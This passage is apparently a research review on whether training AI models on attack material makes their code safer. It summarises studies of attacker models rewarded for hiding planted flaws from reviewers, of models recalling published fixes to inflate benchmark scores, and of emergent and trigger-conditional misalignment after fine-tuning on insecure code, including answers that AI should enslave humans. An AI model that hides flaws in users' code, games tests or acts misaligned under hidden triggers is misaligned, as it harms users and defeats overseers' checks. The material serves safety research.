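F is 1 if the patch builds, passes the tests, completes the task and matches its label. A patch labelled vulnerable must allow a working exploit, and a patch labelled clean must not. The term q is the average confidence that four reviewers place in the right answer. If their confidences are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, q is 0.5 and the attacker's reward for a valid patch is 0.5. The attacker gets no reward for a patch that doesn't build, however badly the reviewers do. The attacker can also be rewarded for a clean patch that looks suspicious, which gives the reviewers practice at avoiding false alarms.

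The main part of the reviewer's reward depends on u, the confidence it gives to the right answer:

s(u) = ½ × (1 − (1 − u)²)

This formula favours honest estimates. Suppose a reviewer estimates a 70% chance that a patch is vulnerable. If it reports 70%, its expected score is about 0.40. If it reports 100%, its expected score is only 0.35, because it gets nothing when it is wrong. The full reward also adjusts for the mix of clean and vulnerable patches and penalises false alarms. It adds credit for locating the flaw when the reviewer searches a whole project.

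The researchers run each patch to decide whether it is vulnerable, because a judge that only reads the code makes too many mistakes. In a test on 600 patches, such a judge flagged 18.3% of those that no exploit worked against and missed 4.6% of those that an exploit did work against. An attacker trained against this judge could earn rewards for code that merely looks dangerous, and the reviewer would learn from the wrong labels. A successful exploit also shows where the attack enters the program and where it takes effect, so the researchers don't have to label the flaw's location by hand.

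### Why one attacker and one reviewer are not enough

A single attacker and reviewer tend to settle on one strategy, after which neither learns much. The reviewer's reward can then keep rising simply because the attacker has stopped improving. Pahwa and colleagues therefore trained four attackers and four reviewers, each a small set of weights added to a shared model. Every 50 rounds, they replaced the weakest one with a variation on stronger ones, favouring variety when deciding which to keep.

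The group also makes the training signal fairer. The researchers give two models on the same side an identical task and identical opponents, then compare their rewards:

A_i = R_i − average reward of the other models on the same task

Suppose two attackers earn 0.2 and 0.3 on a hard task, and two others earn 0.8 and 0.9 on an easy one. If training compares each attempt with the average of all four, 0.55, it discourages both attempts at the hard task. Comparing only attempts at the same task gives the one that earned 0.3 an advantage of 0.1, so training reinforces it. This change alone raised the reviewer's final accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

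### How well the reviewer performed

Pahwa and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable patches the reviewer flags and the share of clean patches it lets through. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter reviewer that trained on a single web application, with the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison:

| Reviewer | Application used in training | Four unseen applications |
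|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Supervised security training | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| One attacker and one reviewer | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Full method | 87.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no added training | 71.2% | 60.4% |

The full method beat supervised training by 5.5 points on the unseen applications, which were in languages the reviewer had not trained on. When the attacker stayed fixed during training, the reviewer reached only 60.8%, so most of the gain depended on the attacker adapting.

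Accuracy was still 22 points lower on unseen applications than on the familiar one, so much of what the reviewer learned was specific to that application. Training on six more applications and additional kinds of flaw raised the score on unseen code to 67.6%. Detection of missing permission checks improved the most, from 61.7% to 69.0%.

On unseen applications, the reviewer caught 53% of vulnerable patches at a setting that falsely flagged 10% of clean ones. Half the test patches were vulnerable, far more than a real reviewer would see. If 50 of 1,000 patches were vulnerable, it would catch about 27 of them and falsely flag 95 clean ones, so roughly one alert in five would be correct.

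The researchers trained a different, 9-billion-parameter model to search whole projects. They tested it on 172 published security advisories, where it had to find both where an attack enters and the operation that makes it harmful. It succeeded on 23, compared with 10 after supervised training and 7 with no added training. It solved one of the 31 hardest advisories, while the strongest published agent solved seven.

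All these results concern reviewing. The attacker also writes new code and learns to produce both flawed and clean patches on request, but the researchers measured how well it evaded the reviewers, not how safe its code is when nobody asks for a flaw.

### Abilities trained and abilities tested

A limited search of preprints found no study that trains a model mainly on attacks and then tests the security of the new code it writes, though one may exist. The closest match is AuraForge, for which Wang and colleagues built 679 feature-writing tasks from 344 real projects. Another AI agent wrote the attack tests, so the model being trained learned from the results of attacks without practising them.

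SecureVibe's test-writing task and the flaw detector in SecCoderX, from Wu and colleagues, also come close to isolating how practicing attacks affects the model that writes the code, but neither does.

| Study | What the model practised | What the researchers tested | Security of new code tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, Cyber-Zero | Simulated hacking challenges | Hacking challenges | No |
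| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Real hacking challenges | Hacking challenges | No |
| Li and colleagues, Feyospace-v1 | Ordinary coding; triggering and exploiting flaws | Triggering and exploiting flaws; hacking challenges; misuse | No |
| Lbath and colleagues, CyberForge | Repairing planted flaws | Repairing real flaws | No |
| Pahwa and colleagues, attacker | Writing flawed and clean patches | Evading reviewers | No |
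| Pahwa and colleagues, reviewer | Detecting and locating flaws | Reviewing patches; finding published flaws | No |
| Wang and colleagues, AuraForge | Writing features graded by attacks | Writing features | Yes |

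## Whether models that hack better write safer code

Released models that hack better usually write safer code too. But they are also newer and better at programming in general, so the pattern doesn't show that hacking skill makes the code safer. Experiments offer another explanation for insecure code, which is that models have much of the security knowledge they need but don't apply it while writing.

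### Nine models compared

If skill at attacking carries over to writing secure code, models should rank in roughly the same order on both. The scores for secure coding come from Endor Labs' Agent Security League, and they depend on the harness and the scoring rules. *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) reported a SecPass of 23.5% in July, but Endor Labs' September table lists the same combination of harness and model at 20.1%. A fair comparison therefore uses one harness and one version of the rules.

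It also needs hacking results that show which model is stronger, which Cheng and colleagues supply for the earlier Claude models. On ExploitBench, only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards controlling memory inside V8, so Opus 4.5 ranks lowest. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 flaws through the intended route, about a tenth of Mythos Preview's total.

Opus 4.7's ranking depends on a third test, SCONE-bench, which uses smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The model must find a flaw in a contract and steal the money in a local simulation. Anthropic's May version used 12 attacks that became public only after the models' training cutoffs. Mythos Preview exploited every contract and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited the Truebit contract, so Opus 4.7 ranks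 above Opus 4.6, but the evidence for this is thin.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has taken full control of V8 in a few cases. Claude Fable 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, which it could hardly have done without getting far on most of the flaws.

The table lists these models from weakest to strongest hacker, with secure-writing scores from Endor Labs under the rules it adopted in June.

| Model | SecPass, Claude Code | Secure share, Claude Code | SecPass, Cursor | Secure share, Cursor |
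|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.4% | 12% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.6% | 14% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.8% | 22% | 18.4% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19.0% | 32% | 29.0% | 40% |

The hacking and code-safety rankings match in both harnesses. The four models in Claude Code form six pairs, and in each pair the better hacker also wrote safer code by both measures. The same is true of five of the six pairs in Cursor. The sixth pair, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, is excluded because the two models have no hacking result in common.

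The September scores add four models and three pairs. GPT-6 Astra hacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its secure share in Codex was 42%, compared with 30% for Sol. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) describes this as the largest jump between generations that Endor Labs had recorded for Codex.

The other two pairs compare Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse. The hacking results for Mythos 5.1 can therefore stand in for Fable 5.1, making Fable 5.1 the better hacker in both pairs. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 on both measures of secure code. It also beat Opus 5 on SecPass, but its secure share was a point lower.

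Across the nine models, the better hacker has the higher SecPass score in all 14 pairs and the higher secure share in 13. This evidence is weaker than it looks because several pairs repeat the same two models in another harness, and the better hacker is also the newer model in every pair. Anything else that improves between releases could explain the scores equally well.

Some of the gaps are also too small to trust. *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) puts the uncertainty of a League score at two to three percentage points or more. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 score only 2.2 points apart, as do Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.

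Other models might break the pattern, but they don't have comparable hacking scores. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.7, but its secure share was lower in Claude Code (20% compared with 22%) and higher in Cursor (27% compared with 23%). GPT-5.3 had a secure share of 30% in Cursor, slightly above that of the newer GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.3 got far fewer features working.

### Strong hackers with weak code

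Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding bugs when told to look for them, but it rarely kept comparable ones out of its own code. All 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic reported using the model were genuine. When the model wrote features in Claude Code, 78.2% of them worked, but only 10.6% were also secure. If there were 179 tasks, which would fit these percentages, 140 solutions worked and 121 of those still had a security flaw.

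Opus 4.7 improved on this in April. Haynes reported a SecPass of 22.9% in Cursor and 20.1% in Claude Code, compared with 7.8% and 8.4% for Opus 4.6. No model had passed 20% before. Haynes had previously seen models get better at writing working code without getting better at security, and suggested that Anthropic might have begun investing in security-aware training.

Opus 4.7 lost its record in the June rescoring. Compagna counted 46 runs in which the model had recovered an existing fix, and its scores fell to 18.4% and 16.8%. Opus 4.6's scores rose, so Opus 4.7's score in Cursor went from nearly three times the older model's to about 1.6 times. GPT-5.4, which Endor Labs had tested in March, rose from 17.3% to 21.8% in Codex, above both of Opus 4.7's scores.

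Even after these corrections, Opus 4.7 was six to seven points ahead of Opus 4.6, well beyond the usual uncertainty. The implications for transfer depend on how Anthropic trained it. If the company deliberately held back the model's hacking skills, its code became safer without its hacking getting better, and something else must have caused the improvement. If not, Opus 4.7 is one more new model that improved at both. The Truebit result suggests that its skill with smart contracts, at least, did not decline.

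Fable 5 is the opposite case because it improved a lot at hacking but only a little at writing secure code. It is in the same class of models as Mythos Preview, but its SecPass in Claude Code was only about two points higher than Opus 4.7's, which put it in the middle of the ranking.

The test conditions explain part of this result. Compagna reports that 15 of Fable 5's runs exceeded the 40-minute limit, and that Endor Labs confirmed cheating in 38 of the 200 runs, nearly all of which involved recalling published fixes. According to Compagna, Fable 5's SecPass in the September scoring was 19.6% excluding recalled solutions and 31.8% including them. Fable 5 also placed first in June when it ran in Cursor. Its middling launch score is therefore poor evidence that hacking skill doesn't help, but it shows that a model can be exceptional at exploits and still leave most of its working code open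 to attack.

### What else changes from model to model

A correlation would be more convincing if the models differed only in hacking skill. General programming skill is the most obvious complication, because a solution counts as secure only if it also works. Plate (2026), in *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex*, describes a task in which a program saves a user's credentials to a file that the computer's other users must not be able to read. Every other combination of model and harness got this feature working. GPT-5.5 in Codex used an option that belongs to a different Python function for opening files than the one it called, and the program crashed. The option controls how the file is created, including who can read it, so the model may well have been trying to protect the file. A model with the same security knowledge but better programming skill would have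 scored higher.

General skill doesn't fully explain how secure a model's code is either. In one of the tests Lagonsin reported, the model with the most working code came last on security. The harness can also change the result without any change in the model's hacking knowledge, and Ong and Vikati found that the web framework can too.

Recalling solutions from training distorts both SecPass and the secure share. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* puts Fable 5.2, the newest Fable model, level with Fable 5.1 on SecPass. Its secure share is much higher, at 57% (36.9 / 64.8) compared with 43% for Fable 5.1 in September. But Endor Labs had removed 63 solutions that Fable 5.2 recalled. This lowered FuncPass and changed the mix of tasks, so the rise from 43% to 57% may be weak evidence of how the model writes code.

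The comparison of Fable 5 with Claude Sonnet 5, which left out recalled solutions and timeouts, controls for several of these problems. On the Cursor tasks that both models finished, Compagna found that they wrote working code almost equally often (93.7% for Fable 5 and 93.0% for Sonnet 5), but Fable 5's SecPass was 19 points higher. If Fable 5 is also the better hacker, as its class suggests, this is the best evidence for transfer among the League results, because a difference in programming skill can't explain the gap.

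Another possible explanation, which Compagna suspects, is that Fable 5 relies more on patterns it remembers. On those tasks, Fable 5 read or searched the code about 17 times per task, compared with 28 for Sonnet 5, and it ran tests after editing slightly less often. It was also caught recalling published fixes more often, in 14.5% of Cursor runs compared with 8.5%, and other recalled fixes may have gone undetected.

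Developers have already built pairs of models that suit this test better. GPT-5.5-Cyber comes from GPT-5.5 and is much better at building exploits. Google fine-tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had a SecPass of 17.9% in Cursor. The June ranking includes neither security version. Running each one in the same harness as its parent would hold most of the model constant, although the extra training might also improve general programming ability.

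### Knowledge that models don't use

The rival explanation is that insecure code comes from habit more than ignorance. One task that Fable 5 attempted in both harnesses illustrates this. Wagtail, a program for managing websites, lets editors add a line of help text to a form. The program has to neutralise any code in that text before showing it on a page, or an editor could run scripts in other people's browsers. Compagna found that in Cursor, the model searched the project for the functions that do this and used one of them. In Claude Code, it copied the text through unchanged and never mentioned the danger in its record of the work. Because the model was the same, it had the same knowledge in both harnesses.

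Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, looked for unused knowledge inside models. As a model reads code, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to judge from these numbers whether the code was vulnerable:

score = W · s + b

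Here s is the list of the model's activations at the last token, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The probe can do little analysis of its own, so it works well only if the activations already separate vulnerable code from safe code.

The researchers also asked each model directly, with a description of the weakness, two vulnerable examples and two safe ones. The table shows how often each method was right on a balanced set of nine kinds of weakness, where guessing gives 50%:

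| Model | Asking the model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 49% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40% | 82% |

For path traversal, the flaw in the download function, the 7B model correctly identified 43% of the vulnerable examples and 53% of the safe ones, which is no better than guessing. Larger models had clearer internal signals but didn't give better answers, so they seem to have gained knowledge without getting better at using it.

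The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The 14B version gave no usable answer about 27% of the time and was right roughly 55% of the time when it did answer. The probe was trained on 50 to 150 labelled examples of each weakness, while the prompt contained only four. The probe may also have picked up incidental clues. Secure versions often contain an extra check, so a probe could do quite well by detecting longer code.

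Yu and colleagues then tested whether the signal could affect what a model writes. Their simplest method takes the difference between the average activations for secure and vulnerable code:

Δ = average(s for secure code) − average(s for vulnerable code)

The probe checks the model's activations at every token the model writes. If they resemble those for vulnerable code, the system adds Δ to push them towards the secure side. The push gets weaker as the program gets longer, because repeated corrections would otherwise build up and spoil the code. A variant without this weakening cut the 7B model's score on ordinary programming tasks from 79.9% to 69.6%.

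The best of four variants raised the share of the 7B model's code that passed a static analyser from 76.8% to 85.7%, and the model's ordinary programming score rose slightly. The gains for the 3B and 14B models were only about one point. The researchers also reversed the push, to try to make the code less secure. On the 7B model, two of the four variants made the code more secure than before, and the other two lowered the share by about one point. If the direction had captured the model's representation of security, reversing it should have made the code less secure. Yu and colleagues suggest that corrections for different weaknesses partly cancelled each other out.

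The study is good evidence that small models encode more information about flaws than their answers show. It is weaker evidence that using this information would make their code safe, and the researchers did not probe any frontier model.

### Showing a model good and bad examples

If a model only needs a reminder to write secure code, a secure example might be enough. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They chose 200 functions from real C and C++ projects, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one. The models wrote new code based on one version or the other, with the same instructions for both. Those instructions ranged from loosely following the example's style to copying its pattern exactly.

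Models wrote flawed code only 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points more often when given the vulnerable version of an example than when given the patched one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. About 45% of the code was vulnerable whichever version they were given. The researchers concluded that models don't pick up flaws from a single example, and that a patched example doesn't make their code safer either.

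A small effect may still exist. On average, each model produced about 48 flaws only after seeing vulnerable code and about 31 only after seeing the patch. Wu, Li and colleagues describe these numbers as symmetrical, but the first is about 50% larger than the second. Their significance test also treats the two sets of results as unrelated, although both came from the same 200 functions, which makes a small difference harder to detect.

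Errors in judging may also have hidden an effect, because random errors make two groups look more alike than they are. The researchers seem to have used a language model to decide whether the new code was vulnerable. In another of their experiments, the same six models were poor at this task, with F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.66 on a balanced set of functions. Renaming parts of the code or adding fake safety checks misled them further.

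Even a modest effect would contrast with the experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which naming the relevant weakness greatly improved the code. A patched function contains the right check but not the reason for it. A model could copy the style of the safe download function without learning that user-supplied file names are dangerous. If that is why the patches didn't help, attack training has an advantage over secure examples, because every successful attack shows the model what a missing check allows.

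Wu, Li and colleagues also found that security can get worse while programming skill stays the same. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on public online comments that contained no code. Automatic checkers then gave 16% more warnings about the models' Python code after training on harmless comments, and 34% more after training on toxic ones. The code worked at least as often as before. These percentages are weak evidence about real risk, because they count checker warnings on short puzzles with little to attack. But training on comments presumably did not erase the models' knowledge of security, so a change of habit is the likelier cause.

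### Asking what an attacker would do

Two tasks that only Fable 5.1 has solved securely are examples of a model applying its security knowledge. The first involves Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. An old version served its error log as an ordinary file without checking for a login, so anyone on the network could read the log, which could contain sensitive data. Compagna reports that Fable 5.1 spent 38 turns reading the code before its first edit. While reading, it noticed that files served this way bypass the login check, so it built a page that requires a login instead.

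The second task was to rebuild a library that removes dangerous code from web pages and converts unusual versions of letters and symbols into their standard forms. The old version converted the text after cleaning it, so harmless-looking text could turn back into working code. Fable 5.1's version converted the text first. The path check in the download function depends on the same order.

Both solutions differed substantially from the official fixes, and Endor Labs found no sign of recall in either. In each case the model had worked out what a hostile user could reach or send, a skill that practice at attacking is supposed to teach. But a model could also learn this skill from secure code and discussions of past flaws, and the two solutions don't show how Fable 5.1 learned it.

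## Risks of training on attack material, and the case for leaving it out

Training on attack material carries risks even if it makes a model's code safer, and the risks depend on the material. Examples of insecure code can teach a model to write more insecure code, and in some experiments they also led models to give malicious answers on subjects unrelated to programming. Knowledge of how to exploit flaws makes a model more useful to attackers. One developer, Moonshot, has removed security material from a model's training and published the effect on the model's hacking skill, but not on the safety of its code.

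### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each one, a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant replies with vulnerable code without mentioning the flaw. A download function that lacks the path check would fit this pattern. As the researchers expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. Its answers to other questions also changed, which they had not expected. In some it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave plainly harmful or illegal advice.

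The researchers call this emergent misalignment. To measure it, they picked eight open-ended questions that showed the effect well, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had a second model score the answers for harm and coherence. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before the training and gave them 20% of the time after it. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The fine-tuned models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only for refusals could miss the change.

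Training on secure code did not have this effect. In another control, the training examples kept the same insecure answers, but the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the code was identical, the flaws alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent matters, because an assistant that slips a flaw into a customer's program looks malicious in a way that one answering a teacher's request does not.

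### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Some of the same researchers later found that the teaching context can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked the eight questions again in prompts that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. For models trained on the teaching examples, they placed each question inside a note about preparing materials for a class.

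| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

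The teaching examples had almost no hidden effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time under the classroom prompt. The control therefore works better for some models than for others. Further training on harmless conversations helped more than mixing them in. After 10,000 such conversations, GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, still about ten times its rate under ordinary prompts.

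A coding assistant encounters these triggers in everyday use. A model that behaves well in conversation but badly when asked to fill in a Python template would pass a typical safety test and then be used mostly for the kind of task where it behaves badly.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could partly predict which questions would bring out harmful answers. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations for a question and for all the training prompts, and calculated the distance:

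d = 1 − cos(h, c)

Here h is the list of activations for the question and c is the average list over the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so a small d means the model represents the question much as it represents the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness after training averaged −0.73, so questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. This figure makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers averaged scores over up to 20 questions at a time and reported the best layer of each model. But the correlation is consistent with the results from Dubiński and colleagues.

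### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on secure and on insecure code, twice each. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both runs. Three others were in one run. The first two each have more than 200 billion parameters. Most of the security-training experiments described earlier used models with 3 to 35 billion, so a lack of obvious problems in those experiments would be weak evidence about a frontier model.

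The teaching control is also less reliable in small models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of examples. After training on the insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version. With rates this low, the reversal may not mean much, but the protective effect didn't appear.

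Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early would help. Betley and colleagues tracked a 32-billion-parameter model through training and concluded that stopping early was unlikely to preserve the coding skill without the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that misalignment usually came late. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop at a point where the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment.

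Their result covers more models, but it is of limited use here. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version, so the misalignment was probably already there. The model had also learned to write insecure code, so a company that stopped early would have a better-behaved assistant that still left the path check out of the download function.

### Limited room to learn

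Why should a lesson about code affect answers about anything else? Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested the idea that the training method is partly to blame. Betley and colleagues had used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W alone and adds a correction:

W′ = W + B × A

B and A are thin matrices, and their shared dimension r, called the rank, limits what the correction can express. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a correction of rank 50 has 500,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in W. Cundy hypothesized that a correction with so few adjustable numbers can't easily teach the model a new skill, and instead strengthens something the model already has, such as a malicious character who would write insecure code. If so, a correction of very low rank would change little, one of high rank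 would teach the narrow skill, and misalignment would peak at ranks in between.

Cundy trained a 32-billion-parameter model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, and misalignment did peak at about rank 50. But only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of those came from two questions. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. To fit the larger corrections into memory, Cundy stored the model at lower precision for every rank above 192, which could have affected the results on the falling side of the peak. The experiment is a reason to test for misalignment after low-rank fine-tuning, but not a reason to assume that full fine-tuning is safe.

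### What this means for planted flaws

The danger in these experiments came from training a model to produce insecure code. Learning to repair flawed code teaches a model something different. This favours CyberForge, whose trained models practised only repairs, and methods such as SafeCoder and ProSec, which use insecure code as the answer to avoid. These methods can still have harmful effects, since ProSec's training made a model more willing to help with cyberattacks, but they don't reward the model for deceiving a user.

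The attackers that Pahwa and colleagues trained are a harder case. They are told to produce a flaw, as in the teaching control, but their reward depends on hiding it from a reviewer. The experiments on emergent misalignment didn't test this combination of a legitimate request and practice at deception. Betley and colleagues mention fine-tuning for red-teaming as a common practice that could cause broader misalignment.

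Developers sometimes try to prevent such effects with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look expected. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without a system prompt, but gave misaligned answers when a harmless one called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". In a separate experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, repeating the training instruction produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% when the model had written its own. Reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own attempts, so it may be somewhat safer on this point.

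The simplest protection is to keep the model that plants flaws separate from the one customers use. Pahwa and colleagues trained their attackers as add-on sets of weights, which a developer can leave out of a product. If one model has to do both jobs, the developer should test it with coding prompts like those used in training, since problems may not show up in conversation alone.

### Removing insecure code from the training data

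If training on insecure code leads a model to write insecure code, a developer could filter out the insecure examples. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) tested this with 113,811 Python functions from public projects. The static analyser Bandit flagged 6,965 of them, about 6%. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5, a small code model, on the full set and another on the functions Bandit had not flagged. They then gave both copies five short descriptions of functions that programmers often write unsafely.

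The only security difference was in a function that checks whether a user exists in a database. The copy trained on everything inserted the user's name directly into the command, which allows SQL injection, while the filtered copy used placeholders. On three of the other tasks, both copies wrote code too broken to judge, in one case repeating the same lines dozens of times. On the fifth, both wrote safe code.

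Xia and Alalfi call this weak evidence, and it may be even weaker than they suggest. Each copy produced the same function in all three trials, so the result depends on a single pair of functions. The safer function needs its syntax repaired, and even then it reports that a user exists whenever the query runs without an error, whether or not the query finds anyone. CodeT5 had also been trained on public code before the experiment, so the filter affected only the last stage of its training.

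Flawed code is more useful paired with a corrected version than deleted. SVEN, SafeCoder and ProSec all improved security by using such pairs. A filter that removes the insecure half of each pair also removes the clearest illustration of what the missing check looks like.

### Attack knowledge in other people's hands

A model that can exploit flaws can do so for anyone who can give it instructions. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and check who its users are. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't take them back, and other people can run the model on their own computers and train away its refusals.

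Safeguards on open models may also be weak from the start. NIST reports that Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, attempted exploit development and attacks during evaluations by the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, and that its safeguards did not stop it. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

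*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. A delay gives defenders time to repair software but does not reduce the model's skill at attacks. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, tried to reduce that skill.

### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training continued, and that it traced the improvement to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but that is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of those security tasks.

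Before the open release, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It also trained a version without the cuts and gave both versions an exploit-building test. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its own choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores:

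| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success on a single attempt fell from about 54% to 43%. But the released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the uncut version had gained over K3, so most of the improvement in hacking didn't depend on the extra security data. This supports Anthropic's claim that such skills can come from general progress in coding and reasoning, though K3's own training may have included security material that its successor inherited.

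The cuts served Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). They moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it on this test, but the test is internal, so outsiders can't inspect the tasks or repeat the comparison. Outsiders could also try to restore the hacking ability Moonshot removed. Small models improved a great deal with a few hundred hacking examples in CTF-Dojo, though fine-tuning a model with about 3 trillion parameters would cost far more.

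The accounts of Moonshot's announcement mention no test of whether either version writes secure code, and a limited web search found none by anyone else. The accounts do report that the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. That benchmark measures general coding skill and doesn't check the code for vulnerabilities.

This is a missed opportunity, because the two versions nearly provide the experiment that could settle whether attack knowledge transfers to writing secure code. Moonshot could give both the same feature-writing tasks and compare the secure share of their working code. The test would need to be large, because if each version solved about a third of 200 tasks securely, a gap of less than nine percentage points could be due to chance. Comparing the results task by task would lower that threshold somewhat. A drop in security would also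 be ambiguous if the removed data included lessons on defence. Outsiders can test only the released version, since Moonshot hasn't announced plans to publish the other.

### Does safe coding require attack knowledge?

Critics of excluding hacking material from training argue that the resulting model would write insecure code without detecting the flaws. Much of that code would go straight onto the internet, where criminals could take over the machines running it. At best, the model would warn users that it couldn't write secure code, and users in a hurry would ignore the warning. On this view, a model that couldn't program at all would be safer than one whose code seems to work but has security flaws.

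Supporters reply that writing safe code and breaking into software require different knowledge. A programmer needs to know the common flaws, many of which are ordinary bugs, and how to avoid them. Techniques for defeating a computer's built-in protections do not help with this, because the compiler and operating system supply those protections automatically. Supporters would therefore keep lessons about common flaws and remove the rest, including details of recently discovered vulnerabilities.

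The evidence mostly supports the claim that a programmer can write safe code without knowing how to carry out attacks. Xu, Wu and colleagues got much safer code just by naming the relevant weaknesses, and PurpCode's training improved its security scores without any practice at breaking into systems. Likewise, a programmer writing a safe download function needs to know a rule about paths and gains nothing from knowing how to take control of a browser's memory.

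The critics also overlook how much insecure code models already write with security material in their training. More than half of Claude Fable 5.1's working solutions in the September League results still had the targeted flaw. Removing security knowledge could make this worse, but a lack of knowledge isn't the main cause now.

The critics have a stronger argument about where to draw the line. SecureVibe's most detailed hints and its test-writing task both come close to a proof of vulnerability, so a broad filter for attack material could remove them. Moonshot removed "security-related" data, a category broad enough to cover both, and possibly lessons on path traversal too.

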